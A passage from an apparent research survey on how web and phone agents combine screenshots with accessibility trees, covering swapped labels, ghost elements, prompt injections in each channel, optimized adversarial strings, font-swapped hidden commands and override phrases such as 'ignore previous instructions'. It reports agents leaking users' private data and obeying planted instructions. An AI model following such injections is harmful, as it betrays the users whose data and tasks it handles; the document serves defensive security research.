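Zhang and colleagues checked this by giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B and OS-Atlas-7B the same 256 phone probes in all four formats. In the table, "wrong" is the share of clicks on anything but the right element, and "follows structure" is the share on the element that has the requested label in the swapped list.

| Action format | Qwen: wrong, true labels | Qwen: follows structure | Qwen: wrong, swapped labels | OS-Atlas: wrong, true labels | OS-Atlas: follows structure | OS-Atlas: wrong, swapped labels |
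|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| Element identifier | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Index | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Text label | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Changing only the action format raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's structure-following rate from 0.11 to 0.98. But a model with a low rate can still click the wrong element. With coordinates and swapped labels, Qwen2.5-VL-7B hit the right element half the time, the mislabelled one 11% of the time, and something else the other 39%. OS-Atlas hit the right element only 7% of the time.

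Coordinates also have a price on ordinary screens, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed 43% of its targets. If a share p of its actions involved swapped labels, its overall error rates would be:

```
index:       0.04 × (1 − p) + 0.95 × p
coordinate:  0.43 × (1 − p) + 0.50 × p
```

The two are equal when p is about 0.46, so this model would make fewer mistakes with coordinates only if nearly half of its actions involved a swapped label. The mistakes may not be equally serious, though, since a stray click on an empty part of the screen usually does less harm than a mistaken click on Delete.

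Swapped text misleads models trained to point less often. UGround and Aguvis, which answer with a coordinate, followed it on 2% to 7% of the probes, while OS-Atlas, answering with an index, did so on 96% to 97%. Aguvis had about the same error rate with swapped labels as with true ones, 11% on web tasks and 20% on phones. UGround's error rate also changed little on web tasks, but on phones it rose from 23% with true labels to 36% with swapped ones.

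All three agents are built on the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-VL-7B, so the underlying model does not explain the difference. Differences in their training might explain it, but OS-Atlas's structure-following rate fell to 0.12 when it had to give coordinates. The action format is therefore a better explanation than any trust in lists that OS-Atlas acquired in training.

### How much coordinates cost a stronger model

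The 43% miss rate reflects the use of a small general model more than the use of coordinates. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,910 short tasks with common web controls such as date pickers, sliders and menus. In one setup, the model received a screenshot and the accessibility tree and named elements by identifier. In another, it received only the screenshot and gave coordinates.

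| Model | Tasks completed with identifiers | Tasks completed with coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0% | 50.5% |

GPT-5 mini lost a third of the tasks when it used coordinates instead of identifiers, but GPT-5.4 did slightly better with coordinates. GPT-5.4's result varied with page clutter. It scored 86.1% with coordinates and 81.6% with identifiers when there was no clutter, but 72.6% with coordinates and 82.3% with identifiers when there was a medium amount. The input changed along with the action format, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the difference comes from the format.

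*D-GARA* (2025), a test of phone agents, separated the two a little better. The models chose what to do from the screenshot in both conditions. In one, they took the click position from the phone's layout file, and in the other they had to estimate it from the screenshot. Gemini 2.5's success rate was almost 35% lower when it had to estimate the position. AgentCPM-GUI, a model trained for such interfaces, lost less. The newer models in the table lose much less or nothing, so the drop seems to be shrinking.

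Some coordinate errors come from the program that carries out the clicks, not from the model. *WebFovea* reports that none of 1,312 clicks landed in the right or bottom quarter of the screen. The model was receiving a shrunken screenshot, and the program applied the model's coordinates to the full-size page without rescaling them, so every click landed at three-quarters of the intended distance from the top-left corner. After a correction, three clicks that had missed by 122 to 189 pixels landed within 5 pixels of their targets. The corrected version completed 20 of 24 tasks, up from 8, though it also included other changes. A similar fault might explain why OS-Atlas, a model built to operate interfaces, missed a surprising 77% of ordinary targets.

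### Whether the model could have clicked correctly

A wrong click doesn't prove that the model believed the false label, and in the text-label format it is almost no evidence of that. A model that correctly identifies the Save button will answer "Save", and a program that looks up the word in the swapped list will click Delete. The model would have to answer "Delete" for the program to click Save. The rate of 0.98 is therefore close to what a model with entirely correct beliefs would get.

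With the index format, the models seem to match the requested label to the text in the list. They could instead find Save in the screenshot, estimate its position, and pick the entry with matching coordinates, even if its text reads "Delete". In a control test, Zhang and colleagues swapped the coordinates of two entries and kept their texts true. A model that matched positions would have picked the wrong entry, but errors stayed near zero.

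A model may notice the mismatch and still be unable to act on it. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent's program extracts a short command from the model's answer and discards the explanation. If the model writes that the upper button is Save but answers 4, the program clicks number 4.

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate belief from format. They gave GPT-5.4 a click task based on the 120 web-text conflicts and grouped its clicks by what it had said was on the screen.

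| GPT-5.4's stated belief | Probes | Clicked the wrong element | "Not found" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the page structure | 66 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Matches the screenshot | 54 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

Both groups worked from lists corrupted in the same way, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the wrong action follows from the belief and not from the corruption alone. Belief probably does play a part, since GPT-5.4 clicked the wrong element in about 43 of 66 cases when its belief was wrong, against 14 of 54 when its belief was correct. But it stopped in all the other cases and never clicked the right element in either group, so a correct belief made it more likely to stop but did not help it finish the task.

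The comparison is also observational, because nobody assigned the model's beliefs at random. If some labels were small or hard to read, that could have led GPT-5.4 both to accept the false text and to click the wrong element. A stronger test would change the model's belief while keeping the list and the format the same. In a test close to this on MiniWoB++, instructing four open-weight models to trust the screenshot barely changed how often they clicked the mislabelled element (93–98% without the instruction, 92–97% with it). A similar instruction had reversed 82% of GPT-5.4's structure-based answers on web text. The models differ, but the contrast fits the idea that selecting elements by index makes it hard for a model to act on what the screenshot shows.

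When an agent names elements by number, the element list can determine what each number refers to, but the screenshot can still determine which number the agent picks. On a shop page that lists twenty similar products, for example, the agent may choose among them by their pictures. Han and colleagues altered a single image on a page so that agents would prefer the item it belonged to. Agents that select numbered or tagged elements then chose that item in 85% to 96% of tasks, depending on the agent. These are worst-case figures, since the researchers had full access to the agents' code and to the open-weight models they used to design the images.

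### Clicking on something that isn't there

Using coordinates to specify actions protected the models against swapped labels, but not against ghost nodes, which are list entries for elements that do not exist on the screen. Zhang and colleagues added a ghost node and asked the agent to act on its label. With coordinates, Qwen2.5-VL-7B acted on the nonexistent element on 84% of probes, and OS-Atlas did so on all of them. The rates in the other action formats were 94% to 100%.

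The models pointed at ghost nodes, which they couldn't see, more accurately than at visible targets, of which Qwen2.5-VL-7B had missed 43% and OS-Atlas 77%. They probably copied the position from the list, where every entry includes its centre coordinates. When labels were swapped, they could find the requested word on the screen and mostly pointed by sight. Only the list contained a ghost node's label, so they took the position from there too.

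Results from desktop agents also suggest that models copy positions from the text. When Takeshita and colleagues tested the parts of their tree-shortening method separately, the most successful part removed redundant text and gave each element's centre instead of its top-left corner. They think giving the centre may have helped because a click on the exact corner of a button can miss it. This change would matter little to a model that aimed using the screenshot.

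So these agents were not screenshot-only, even though they answered in coordinates. *When Agents See Differently* (2026), a security study of phone agents, points out that attacks confined to accessibility data would not affect a true screenshot-only agent. An agent given both channels and asked for coordinates can still follow the page structure when the screenshot doesn't contain what it is looking for.

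The task also made the mistake more likely. The agent was told to click a label that appeared only in the list. It should have reported that the element was not visible, or scrolled to look for it, but a request to click something strongly suggests that it exists.

### When the page moves before the click

Element references have an advantage when a page changes while the model is thinking, which often takes 5 to 15 seconds. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents on pages that changed between the agent's last look and its click. In five of the 14 cases, the layout shifted, for example when an advertisement or a subscription box appeared where the target had been.

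All seven agents that clicked by coordinates failed these five cases, and the three that used element references passed them. One of the seven, Midscene, reads the page structure but clicks by coordinates, so its failure suggests that the action format mattered more here than the input. A coordinate click hits whatever is at that point when the click arrives. An element reference still works after the element moves, and if the element is gone, the action usually fails instead of hitting something else.

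None of the ten agents handled changed values. In one case, the user wanted a ticket only if it cost $600 or less. The agent saw a price of $500 and decided to buy, but by the time it clicked, the price was $700. The Buy button was still the same element in the same place, so neither format could show that the ticket now cost more than the user's limit.

The same reference number or label can also refer to a different element after the page updates. The system in *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) keeps its references separate from the list it shows the model and checks each one against the live elements before every action. This helps the program reach the element the model chose, but the model could still have chosen it because of a false label.

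### After one wrong click

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether agents recover from an early mistake. They ran MiniWoB++ tasks of up to six clicks in three versions: with true labels throughout, with two labels swapped at every step, and with two swapped only at the first step. In the last version, everything the agent saw after its first click was accurate.

| Model | Success, true labels | Success, first step swapped | Success, every step swapped |
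|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Models that followed the false label recovered more often on shorter tasks. On tasks that normally took one click, they still succeeded 41% to 63% of the time, because the next screen revealed the error. On tasks that normally took two or more clicks, the two Qwen models never recovered and InternVL3-8B recovered 3% of the time.

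Those figures come from only 62 episodes per model. InternVL3-8B followed the false label at the first step in about 44 of them, and only some of those were longer tasks, so its 3% can only be a single episode. The episodes also came from only four of the twelve task types that Zhang and colleagues started with, and nearly half (30) involved pressing buttons in a set order. An agent that presses the wrong button first in such a task may be unable to correct the mistake, whereas on many real websites it could go back a page. The low recovery rate may therefore reflect mistakes that couldn't be undone as much as mistakes the agents failed to notice.

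Agents don't necessarily go back when they can, though. Han and colleagues tested one agent with five different models on 1,710 shopping and booking tasks across 13 public websites. The agent chose the item with the altered image in 90.0% of tasks and went on to buy or book it in 86.9% of all tasks. Page errors, pop-ups or login requirements caused most of the runs that stopped between those two steps. The chosen item was at least a plausible match for the request, so the later pages may have given the agent little reason to doubt its choice.

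## The same injection delivered through the screenshot, the accessibility tree or both

Whether an agent obeys a prompt injection may also depend on the channel that carries it. In *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by showing an agent the same kind of attack in its screenshot, its accessibility tree, or both.

### One attack, three ways to deliver it

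The agent was Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, working on 125 small web tasks from MiniWoB++. Its prompt contained a fictional user's details, including a password and a credit card number, and allowed the model to use them only when the task required it. A second copy of Gemma, acting as the attacker, saw the page and the user's task but not the private details, and wrote HTML to insert into the page. In one example, the user wanted to choose a date and submit it. The attacker added a fake date error with a form asking for an email address, and the agent filled in the user's email address.

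Inserting HTML normally changes both the screenshot and the accessibility tree. To separate their effects, Liu and colleagues gave the agent the altered version of one and the clean version of the other. The attacker worked the same way in every condition, and each condition had 1,000 episodes, eight per task.

| Where the injection appeared | Revealed private data (± standard error) | Completed the task safely | Neither |
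|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Not reported | 36.9% | – |
| Accessibility tree only | 24.1% ± 1.4 | 15.9% | 60.0% |
| Screenshot only | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 15.6% | 50.0% |
| Both | 35.7% ± 1.5 | 15.8% | 48.5% |

The standard errors show which of these differences to take seriously:

```
screenshot − tree:  34.4 − 24.1 = 10.3   standard error = √(1.5² + 1.4²) = 2.1
both − screenshot:  35.7 − 34.4 =  1.3   standard error = √(1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.1
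```

The first difference is about five times its standard error, and its 95% interval runs from about 6 to 14 points. The second is smaller than its standard error, and its interval runs from about −3 to 5 points, so it's unclear whether adding the tree helped the attacker.

These standard errors treat the 1,000 episodes as independent. The episodes come in groups of eight on the same task, and outcomes within a task are probably correlated, which would make the real uncertainty larger. The first difference would still be clear unless that correlation were above about 0.8. Using the same tasks in every condition should also make the comparison more precise than this calculation assumes.

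An injection in the accessibility tree also affected Gemma, cutting safe task completion as much as one in the screenshot did, from 36.9% to about 16%. But the tree injection more often caused the agent to fail at its task without disclosing anything.

The way Liu and colleagues counted leaks may inflate the result for the screenshot. The agent selects page elements by their identifiers in the accessibility tree. When the fake form appears only in the screenshot, its fields have no identifiers, so an agent that believes the form has no valid way to fill it in. They still counted a leak if the private data appeared anywhere in the agent's action, even if the action failed. The 34.4% therefore measures how often the agent tried to use private data when it shouldn't have, and the share of cases in which the data would have reached an attacker could be much lower.

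### Why two routes did little better than one

If the two channels gave the attacker two independent chances, an attack on both would fail only when both chances failed:

```
1 − (1 − 0.241) × (1 − 0.344) = 0.50
```

The actual rate was 35.7%, over 14 points lower. One possible reason is that the same tasks were vulnerable through both channels. Suppose attacks could work on only 40% of the tasks. To produce the overall rates, a tree injection would have to succeed about 60% of the time on those tasks, and a screenshot injection 86% of the time. Even if the two injections succeeded independently within each vulnerable task, using both would succeed on 94% of those tasks, or 38% of all tasks, which is close to the actual 35.7%.

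The user's task can greatly affect how often an agent tries to follow injected instructions. In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) put malicious instructions in emails. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to carry them out in 97% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but in only 17% when the user had asked for a summary. Replying already involves sending a message, so an instruction to send something may look less out of place.

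The shortfall could also arise because both channels carried the same message. A model that recognizes a fake error in the screenshot will probably recognize it in the tree as well, so the second copy adds little to the attacker's chance of success. Separate success rates for each task would help distinguish these explanations. If shared difficulty fully explains the shortfall, the independent prediction should average about 36% instead of 50% when calculated task by task.

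In Liu and colleagues' experiments, Gemma revealed private data about as often when the fake form appeared only in the screenshot as when it also appeared in the accessibility tree. This result gives little support to their argument that an attack is far harder to detect when both channels agree.

### Experiments that point elsewhere

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, found no clear effect from adding a screenshot to the accessibility tree. They built copies of popular websites and put persuasive text with a link or button in places that ordinary users can edit, such as the location of a calendar event. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked the link or button. On the calendar site, Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked in 9 of 104 runs (8.7%) with the accessibility tree alone and in 11 of 105 (10.5%) with both the tree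 and a screenshot.

The test by Korgul and colleagues was too small to contradict Liu and colleagues, who found that attacking both channels succeeded about one and a half times as often as attacking the tree alone. The same proportional increase would have raised Korgul and colleagues' 8.7% to about 13%, and they would have needed nearly 900 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting it. The two comparisons also differ because Korgul and colleagues' tree-only agent had no clean screenshot to compare with the injection.

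In VPI-Bench, access to page structure seems to make agents more vulnerable, the reverse of Liu and colleagues' result. Cao and colleagues built 306 test cases on imitations of five services. Some agents controlled a whole computer through screenshots, while others worked in a browser and could also read the injection in the page's HTML. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran in both setups, and the table shows how often it attempted the malicious task.

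| Service | Form of the injection | Screenshots only | Screenshots and HTML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Pop-up | 47.8% | 100% |
| Booking.com | Pop-up | 59.4% | 100% |
| BBC News | Pop-up | 19.4% | 100% |
| Email | Email | 38.5% | 41.7% |
| Messenger | Chat message | 59.0% | 23.3% |

The agents in these columns differ in more than their input channels. Only the screenshot agent ran in Anthropic's framework, which had an extra defence against injections. The two also faced different malicious tasks, some involving files that only the screenshot agent could reach. The order reverses on Messenger, though only 23 of the 306 cases used it. The table therefore doesn't isolate the effect of adding HTML.

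DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, attempted the malicious task in every case on Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News. Page text alone can evidently be enough to hijack an agent.

Text also accounted for most of the effect of an attack on product choice. *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) considers a seller who can edit only their own listing and wants agents to pick it from a page of eight suitable items. One version of the attack reworded the item's description to match the model's preferences. A joint version also altered the item's picture in ways too faint for a person to notice. An agent choosing at random would pick the item 12.5% of the time.

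| Model | Films: text | Films: text and picture | Shopping: text | Shopping: text and picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 59% | 67% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 53% | 56% | 61% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 26% | 32% | 33% | 41% |
| Pixtral Large | 38% | 40% | 17% | 21% |

Jiang, Bai and colleagues describe the joint attack as significantly more powerful, but the picture added only 3.5 points on average. Each figure comes from 100 rounds, so even the largest gain, 8 points, could be due to chance. Pictures can have some effect on their own. In a separate test with altered pictures and unaltered text, GPT-4.1 chose the target 18.8% of the time, up from 11.8%, and Qwen2.5-VL chose it 25.3% of the time, up from 6.5%. But the text attack used persuasive wording while the picture attack used faint noise, so these results don't show how well the same message would work in each channel.

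An older experiment, reported in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2025), found a larger benefit from using both channels. It tested models from 2024, so its rates are now mainly of historical interest. Agents saw pop-ups in a screenshot with numbered elements, and the accessibility tree repeated the message as alternative text. GPT-4 Turbo clicked the pop-up on 92% of the steps where one appeared in desktop tasks, and GPT-4o did so on 62% in web tasks. When the alternative text was left empty, those rates fell to 68% and 43%. The text copy therefore added about 20 points, in nearly the same comparison as Liu and colleagues' last two conditions.

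The biggest gain comes from *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models by attacking a simulated assistant in a public chat channel. Messages alone made the assistant take the attacker's chosen action in 0% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 32% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Messages with an altered image succeeded in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. However, the paper reports no image-only condition for this assistant, so the image might have worked just as well without the text. The assistant's program also surrounded messages from strangers with warnings about untrusted content, which may have protected it better against the text than against the image.

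### Reading a value and obeying an instruction

Liu and colleagues found that Gemma obeyed injections more often when they were in the screenshot. This looks odd given that models in Zhang and colleagues' belief tests often took values from the page structure.

The two results are compatible because only conflicting values force the model to choose between channels. When the screenshot and the tree give different prices, the model has to reject one of them, so following the tree more means following the screenshot less. When the screenshot contains a fake form that the tree lacks, the model can obey the screenshot without rejecting anything in the tree. It could obey injections in both channels 90% of the time or ignore them in both. The 34.4% and 24.1% figures therefore aren't cue weights, and a model that always took prices from the tree could still produce them.

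This explanation follows from how the tests work, but no experiment here checks it by asking one model both kinds of question about the same pages. The two studies have no model in common. The closest match to Gemma-3-27B is the much smaller Gemma3-4B, which Barua and colleagues estimate gives text and images roughly equal weight. If Gemma-3-27B is similar, it has no strong preference for images when it weighs facts, and its response to injections needs some other explanation.

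### Safety training that covers mostly text

Liu and colleagues' explanation is that developers train models to resist attacks mainly with text, so the models are less prepared for the same attacks in images. They cite Yeo and Choi (2025), who found in *Multimodal Prompt Injection Attacks* that image-based injection was the most worrying of the attack types they tested. Zhang, Yu and Yang had guessed something similar. When their pop-ups showed a fake virus warning instead of a message about the user's task, the screenshot agent still clicked them in 90% of steps. Agents that also received the warning as text clicked in 58% of steps in desktop tasks and 1% in web tasks.

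None of these studies varied a model's safety training, so they can't establish the cause. The nearest tests concern jailbreaks, in which the user asks for something harmful, and their results conflict. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* that safety training on text does not automatically carry over to harmful requests in images. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) reports that safety guidance in the prompt also worked less well for images. With that guidance, three open models complied with 0%, 25% and 2% of harmful requests in text, but 52%, 39% and 21% of those in images.

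Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, found the opposite in two commercial models. They gave four models the same 1,000 harmful prompts as plain text and as pictures of text in twelve font sizes. The table compares the results for plain text with those for whichever font size worked best.

| Model | Complied with text | Complied with image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% |
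| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 85.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% |

None of these models complied more often with the images than with the text. Many of the prompts used wording that earlier researchers had developed to defeat text models, which may have favoured text. The result is still evidence against the idea that weaker safety training generally makes images the easier route, though a particular model such as Gemma could be more vulnerable to images.

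Training on text could even protect a model against instructions in images. Chen and colleagues suggest that models get less practice at following such instructions, so they may treat the words as part of a document instead of as a command. If so, a model with little image training has learned less about refusing instructions in pictures but also less about obeying them. Plain instructions in a picture made Claude Opus 4.7 take the attacker's chosen action in none of 100 cases, GPT-5.5 in 9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 18. The protection is limited, because after an automated search for more effective wording, the images succeeded in 47, 47 and 85 cases respectively.

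### How much of the page the injection takes up

A simpler explanation for Gemma's behaviour is that the injection was harder to overlook in the screenshot. MiniWoB++ tasks use an area of only 160 by 210 pixels, and the attacker's prompt advised putting new content on top. In the date example, the fake error was 150 pixels wide and obscured the real controls. The injection added nine entries to the tree ahead of the original ones, but the date box and Submit button were still listed below. An agent reading the attacked tree could continue with its task, while one relying on the attacked screenshot might see no option but to follow the injection.

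Researchers have tested parts of this idea but have not made the key comparison. Zhang, Yu and Yang halved the size of their pop-ups and found only a small drop in clicks. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that compliance rose sharply as the lettering grew from 6 to about 10 pixels, then mostly levelled off once the text was legible. Their pictures contained only the harmful prompt, though, so they didn't test the effect of size when other content is present.

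Studies of dark patterns, designs that push people towards choices they didn't intend, give some indirect support, since many of these designs depend on visual emphasis. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), dark patterns worked on GLM-4.5V in 45% of cases when it read only the accessibility tree and in 65% when it had a screenshot with marked elements. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) tested three agents with vision switched on and off. With vision on, the agents were no more likely to complete the task and avoid the dark pattern, and sometimes they were less likely to. However, switching vision on changes far more than how prominent a dark pattern is, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of visual emphasis.

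An element can also stand out to an agent that sees no screenshot. Korgul and colleagues tested 35 pairs of injections, one version with a button and one with a link, on agents that read only the accessibility tree. Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked 66% of the buttons and 9% of the links, and the other two models clicked 46% and 6%. That gap is several times larger than the gap between Gemma's two channels, so a fair comparison of channels would have to make the injection equally prominent in both. A direct test would keep the wording fixed and vary how much of the screen the injection covers and where it appears in the tree.

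The agent's prompt may also account for some of the screenshot's ten-point lead by drawing attention to the screenshot. In the sample that Liu and colleagues published, the tree comes first and the screenshot last, and the model has to describe what it sees in the screenshot. Order alone can have a large effect, as it did for GPT-5.4 on web text. Liu and colleagues report no run with the order reversed or the instruction removed.

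## Pages built so that machines and people read different things

Researchers planted the injections in those experiments. On the open web, site owners and others also write instructions for AI models into pages, usually where human visitors won't see them. A page can also show visitors a message that a model reading the page's text won't find.

### Instructions that visitors don't see

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) took 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and searched them for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They added matches from two search engines that index internet-connected servers. After discarding tutorials, news stories and other pages that only discussed injections, they had 15,387 confirmed cases. The cases from Common Crawl were on 9,676 pages,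 about eight in every million.

Few of these injections look like the work of criminals. The sites' own operators supplied 78% of them, and most of the rest were in material such as job advertisements and product listings. Of the injections, 4,093 were meant to stop models from reusing personal or copyrighted material, 3,096 were meant to expose bots, for example by asking for a telltale phrase in a job application, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets.

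The largest group, 8,894 injections, tried to disrupt models, mostly by telling them to produce random numbers or other nonsense. Khodayari and colleagues class these as offensive. But one of their examples combines the nonsense request with a notice about AI training, so some of these injections may be another way to drive off scrapers, programs that copy web pages in bulk. (The groups overlap because one injection can have several purposes.)

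Google found a similar mixture in its own scan of Common Crawl, published in April 2026: pranks, search-engine promotion, guidance for AI summaries and attempts to keep AI agents away. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no counts, so the increase may have started from a very small number.

About 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in content that browsers never display. They call this content non-rendered HTML, but most of these injections were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but which are not part of its HTML.

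| Location of the injection | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | 51% |
| Page elements | 4,608 | 30% |
| Structured data, mostly for search engines | 1,996 | 13% |
| Comments in the code | 675 | 4% |
| Page metadata | 221 | 1% |

Browsers don't add headers to the DOM, and they leave comments and nearly all metadata out of the accessibility tree. So most of these injections would never reach an agent that works from screenshots or the tree. That fits their main targets, crawlers and scrapers.

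Only the 4,608 injections in page elements could reach a browser agent. When Khodayari and colleagues reopened those pages in January 2026, 1,583 of the injections were gone and another 86 were on pages that would not load. They judged only 236 of the remaining 2,939 to be visible. Most of the others were in text that was too pale, too small, covered by something else or outside the visible part of the page.

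The study may have overcounted hidden text. It treated any text with a contrast ratio below 4.5 to 1 as hidden, but accessibility guidelines recommend that ratio as a minimum for ordinary text, and many people can read text well below it. Its test for text outside the visible area could also have counted text that a visitor would reach by scrolling.

The survey searched only text, so it can't show whether people who write injections prefer page text to images. Many of its search phrases were orders for the model to abandon its task, so it is unsurprising that 99% of the injections contained such an order.

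### The same injections in four page formats

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether models would obey the injections. They took 100 different injections, each with its original page, and asked 13 models to summarize the pages. Every model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The formats were the raw response (the HTML with its headers), the HTML alone, the plain text left after a program stripped out the HTML tags, and a snapshot, which is Playwright's outline of the rendered page. The snapshot is the closest of the four to what many browser agents read.

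| Page format | Model followed the injection | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The three smallest models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed 8.0% of the injections in plain text. The other groups of models followed between 2.4% and 3.4%.

The published totals imply an even sharper contrast for the ten larger models, which followed about 27 injections in 1,000 plain-text runs but only about 4 in 3,000 runs with the other formats. The small models account for nearly all the remaining injections followed in those other formats.

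Khodayari and colleagues think that structure helps because it reveals that an instruction is hidden. The HTML shows when a sentence is inside a comment or has a font size of one pixel. Plain text lacks those clues, so the same sentence looks like part of the article.

The length of HTML and raw responses may also explain some of the difference. Many runs failed because the page did not fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Excluding these runs raises the HTML rate only from 1.1% to about 1.4%, so the failures probably don't account for most of the difference. But a short instruction may have less influence when it is surrounded by thousands of lines of code.

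Some injections may also have been missing from some formats. An instruction in an HTTP header appears only in the raw response, and the snapshot can drop hidden elements that remain in plain text. A fairer comparison would use only injections that appear in all four formats and would pad the plain text to the length of the HTML.

The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Seed 2.0 Mini, pointed out the injection in 25% of their runs, compared with 5% for the small models. But in six runs across the whole test, a model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

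None of the models received a screenshot or could take actions, so the results show how page format affects a summary. An agent that can click and type might behave differently.

### Optimized text in the accessibility tree

The injections on real pages were mostly crude, and text designed for a particular model can be far more effective. Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, attacked Llama-3.1-8B, one of the small models Khodayari and colleagues also used. The model controlled a browser through BrowserGym, a research framework that gave it the page's accessibility tree and a list of possible actions.

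Johnson and colleagues used a program to search for a string of text that would make the model choose a particular action, instead of writing an instruction in plain English. The program repeatedly altered the string and kept the changes that made the action more probable. It did this for 25 user requests at once, so that the string would work whatever the user had asked for.

They found such a string for each of five real websites. One was meant to make the agent refuse to play on a chess site, another to make it click an advertisement on a brewery tour site, and a third to make it close the tab on Google Translate. When they tried each string with 200 new requests, the lowest success rate was 83%.

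The attack failed more often when the user's request pointed to one obvious action, such as clicking a named logo, presumably because the correct action was so probable that the string could not make the agent choose another.

Johnson and colleagues also optimized a string on eight login pages and tested it on eleven others. The agent gave away both the username and the password on three of the eleven, and at least one of the two on six. The scenario assumed a malicious browser extension that could alter login pages, and such an extension could probably steal a password without an agent's help. The result still suggests that one string can work on pages it was not designed for.

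This kind of search requires access to the model's internal calculations, which the public has only for open-weight models. The strings failed on two other models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The agent had no screenshot, so the experiment can't show whether a clean one would have protected it.

Phone app makers can also put misleading entries in the accessibility tree. *When Agents See Differently* describes apps with tiny, transparent buttons that users are unlikely to notice but that the tree lists like any other button. An app can also change the description of a real button so that the button appears to be locked.

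### Harmless text that looks different on the screen

A page stores its text as character codes, and a font supplies a drawing for each code. Web pages can bring their own fonts, and nothing forces a font to draw an "a" for the code that stands for "a". With an altered font, the stored text and the visible text can be completely different:

```
Stored in the DOM:    k7Qx
Drawn on the screen:  Stop
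```

LayerX, a browser-security company, built a demonstration page using this method and published the results in 2026. The page's DOM contained video-game fan fiction and one block of apparent gibberish. Styling made the story too small to see and the same colour as the background. The font displayed the gibberish as large, readable instructions to run a command that would give an attacker control of the visitor's computer.

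In December 2025, LayerX asked eleven assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Dia, Fellou, Gemini, Genspark, Grok, Leo, Perplexity and Sigma) whether the page was safe. All of them missed the threat and said the page was safe, and many encouraged the user to follow the instructions.

LayerX claims in its summary that a font can compromise every AI system on the market, which goes well beyond what it tested. The test used one page and only assistants that read the HTML without rendering it. These assistants had only one input channel, so they could not choose between channels. An agent with a screenshot would have received the dangerous text and might have recognized it, but LayerX didn't test one.

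Most vendors declined to treat the demonstration as a security flaw. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the company behind Dia said it was outside the scope of their reporting programmes. Perplexity called it a known limitation of language models. Google first gave it a high priority but closed the report in January 2026 because the attack relied too heavily on social engineering (tricking a person). Microsoft accepted the report and, according to LayerX, is the only vendor to have fully addressed the problem.

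The vendors have a point, since the assistants took no harmful action and a person would still have had to run the command. But the user had asked whether the page was safe, and the assistants answered without seeing what the user saw. They could have said they had read only the underlying text.

Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026) advises users to paste the exact command into the assistant, which would be safer than asking about the page. But if the page uses an altered font, the copied text would be the gibberish stored in the page, so the user would have to retype the command or share a screenshot.

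*Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (2025) describes the reverse use of altered fonts, in which a page looks harmless on screen but its stored text contains instructions for a model. Some of these mismatches are not attacks on AI, such as the font-encoded digits that WebFovea's developers encountered.

Documents have the same weakness, because a program usually extracts the text from a file before a model reads it. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) identifies 25 ways the text extracted from a PDF can differ from the visible page. In one, the extracted text has the same letters in a different order.

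*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) reports 31 differences between the visible content of Office files and the text that ten programs extract from them. Five attacks based on these differences misled all eight chat assistants and coding agents tested. None of the attacks contained instructions, so a filter that searches for them would find nothing.
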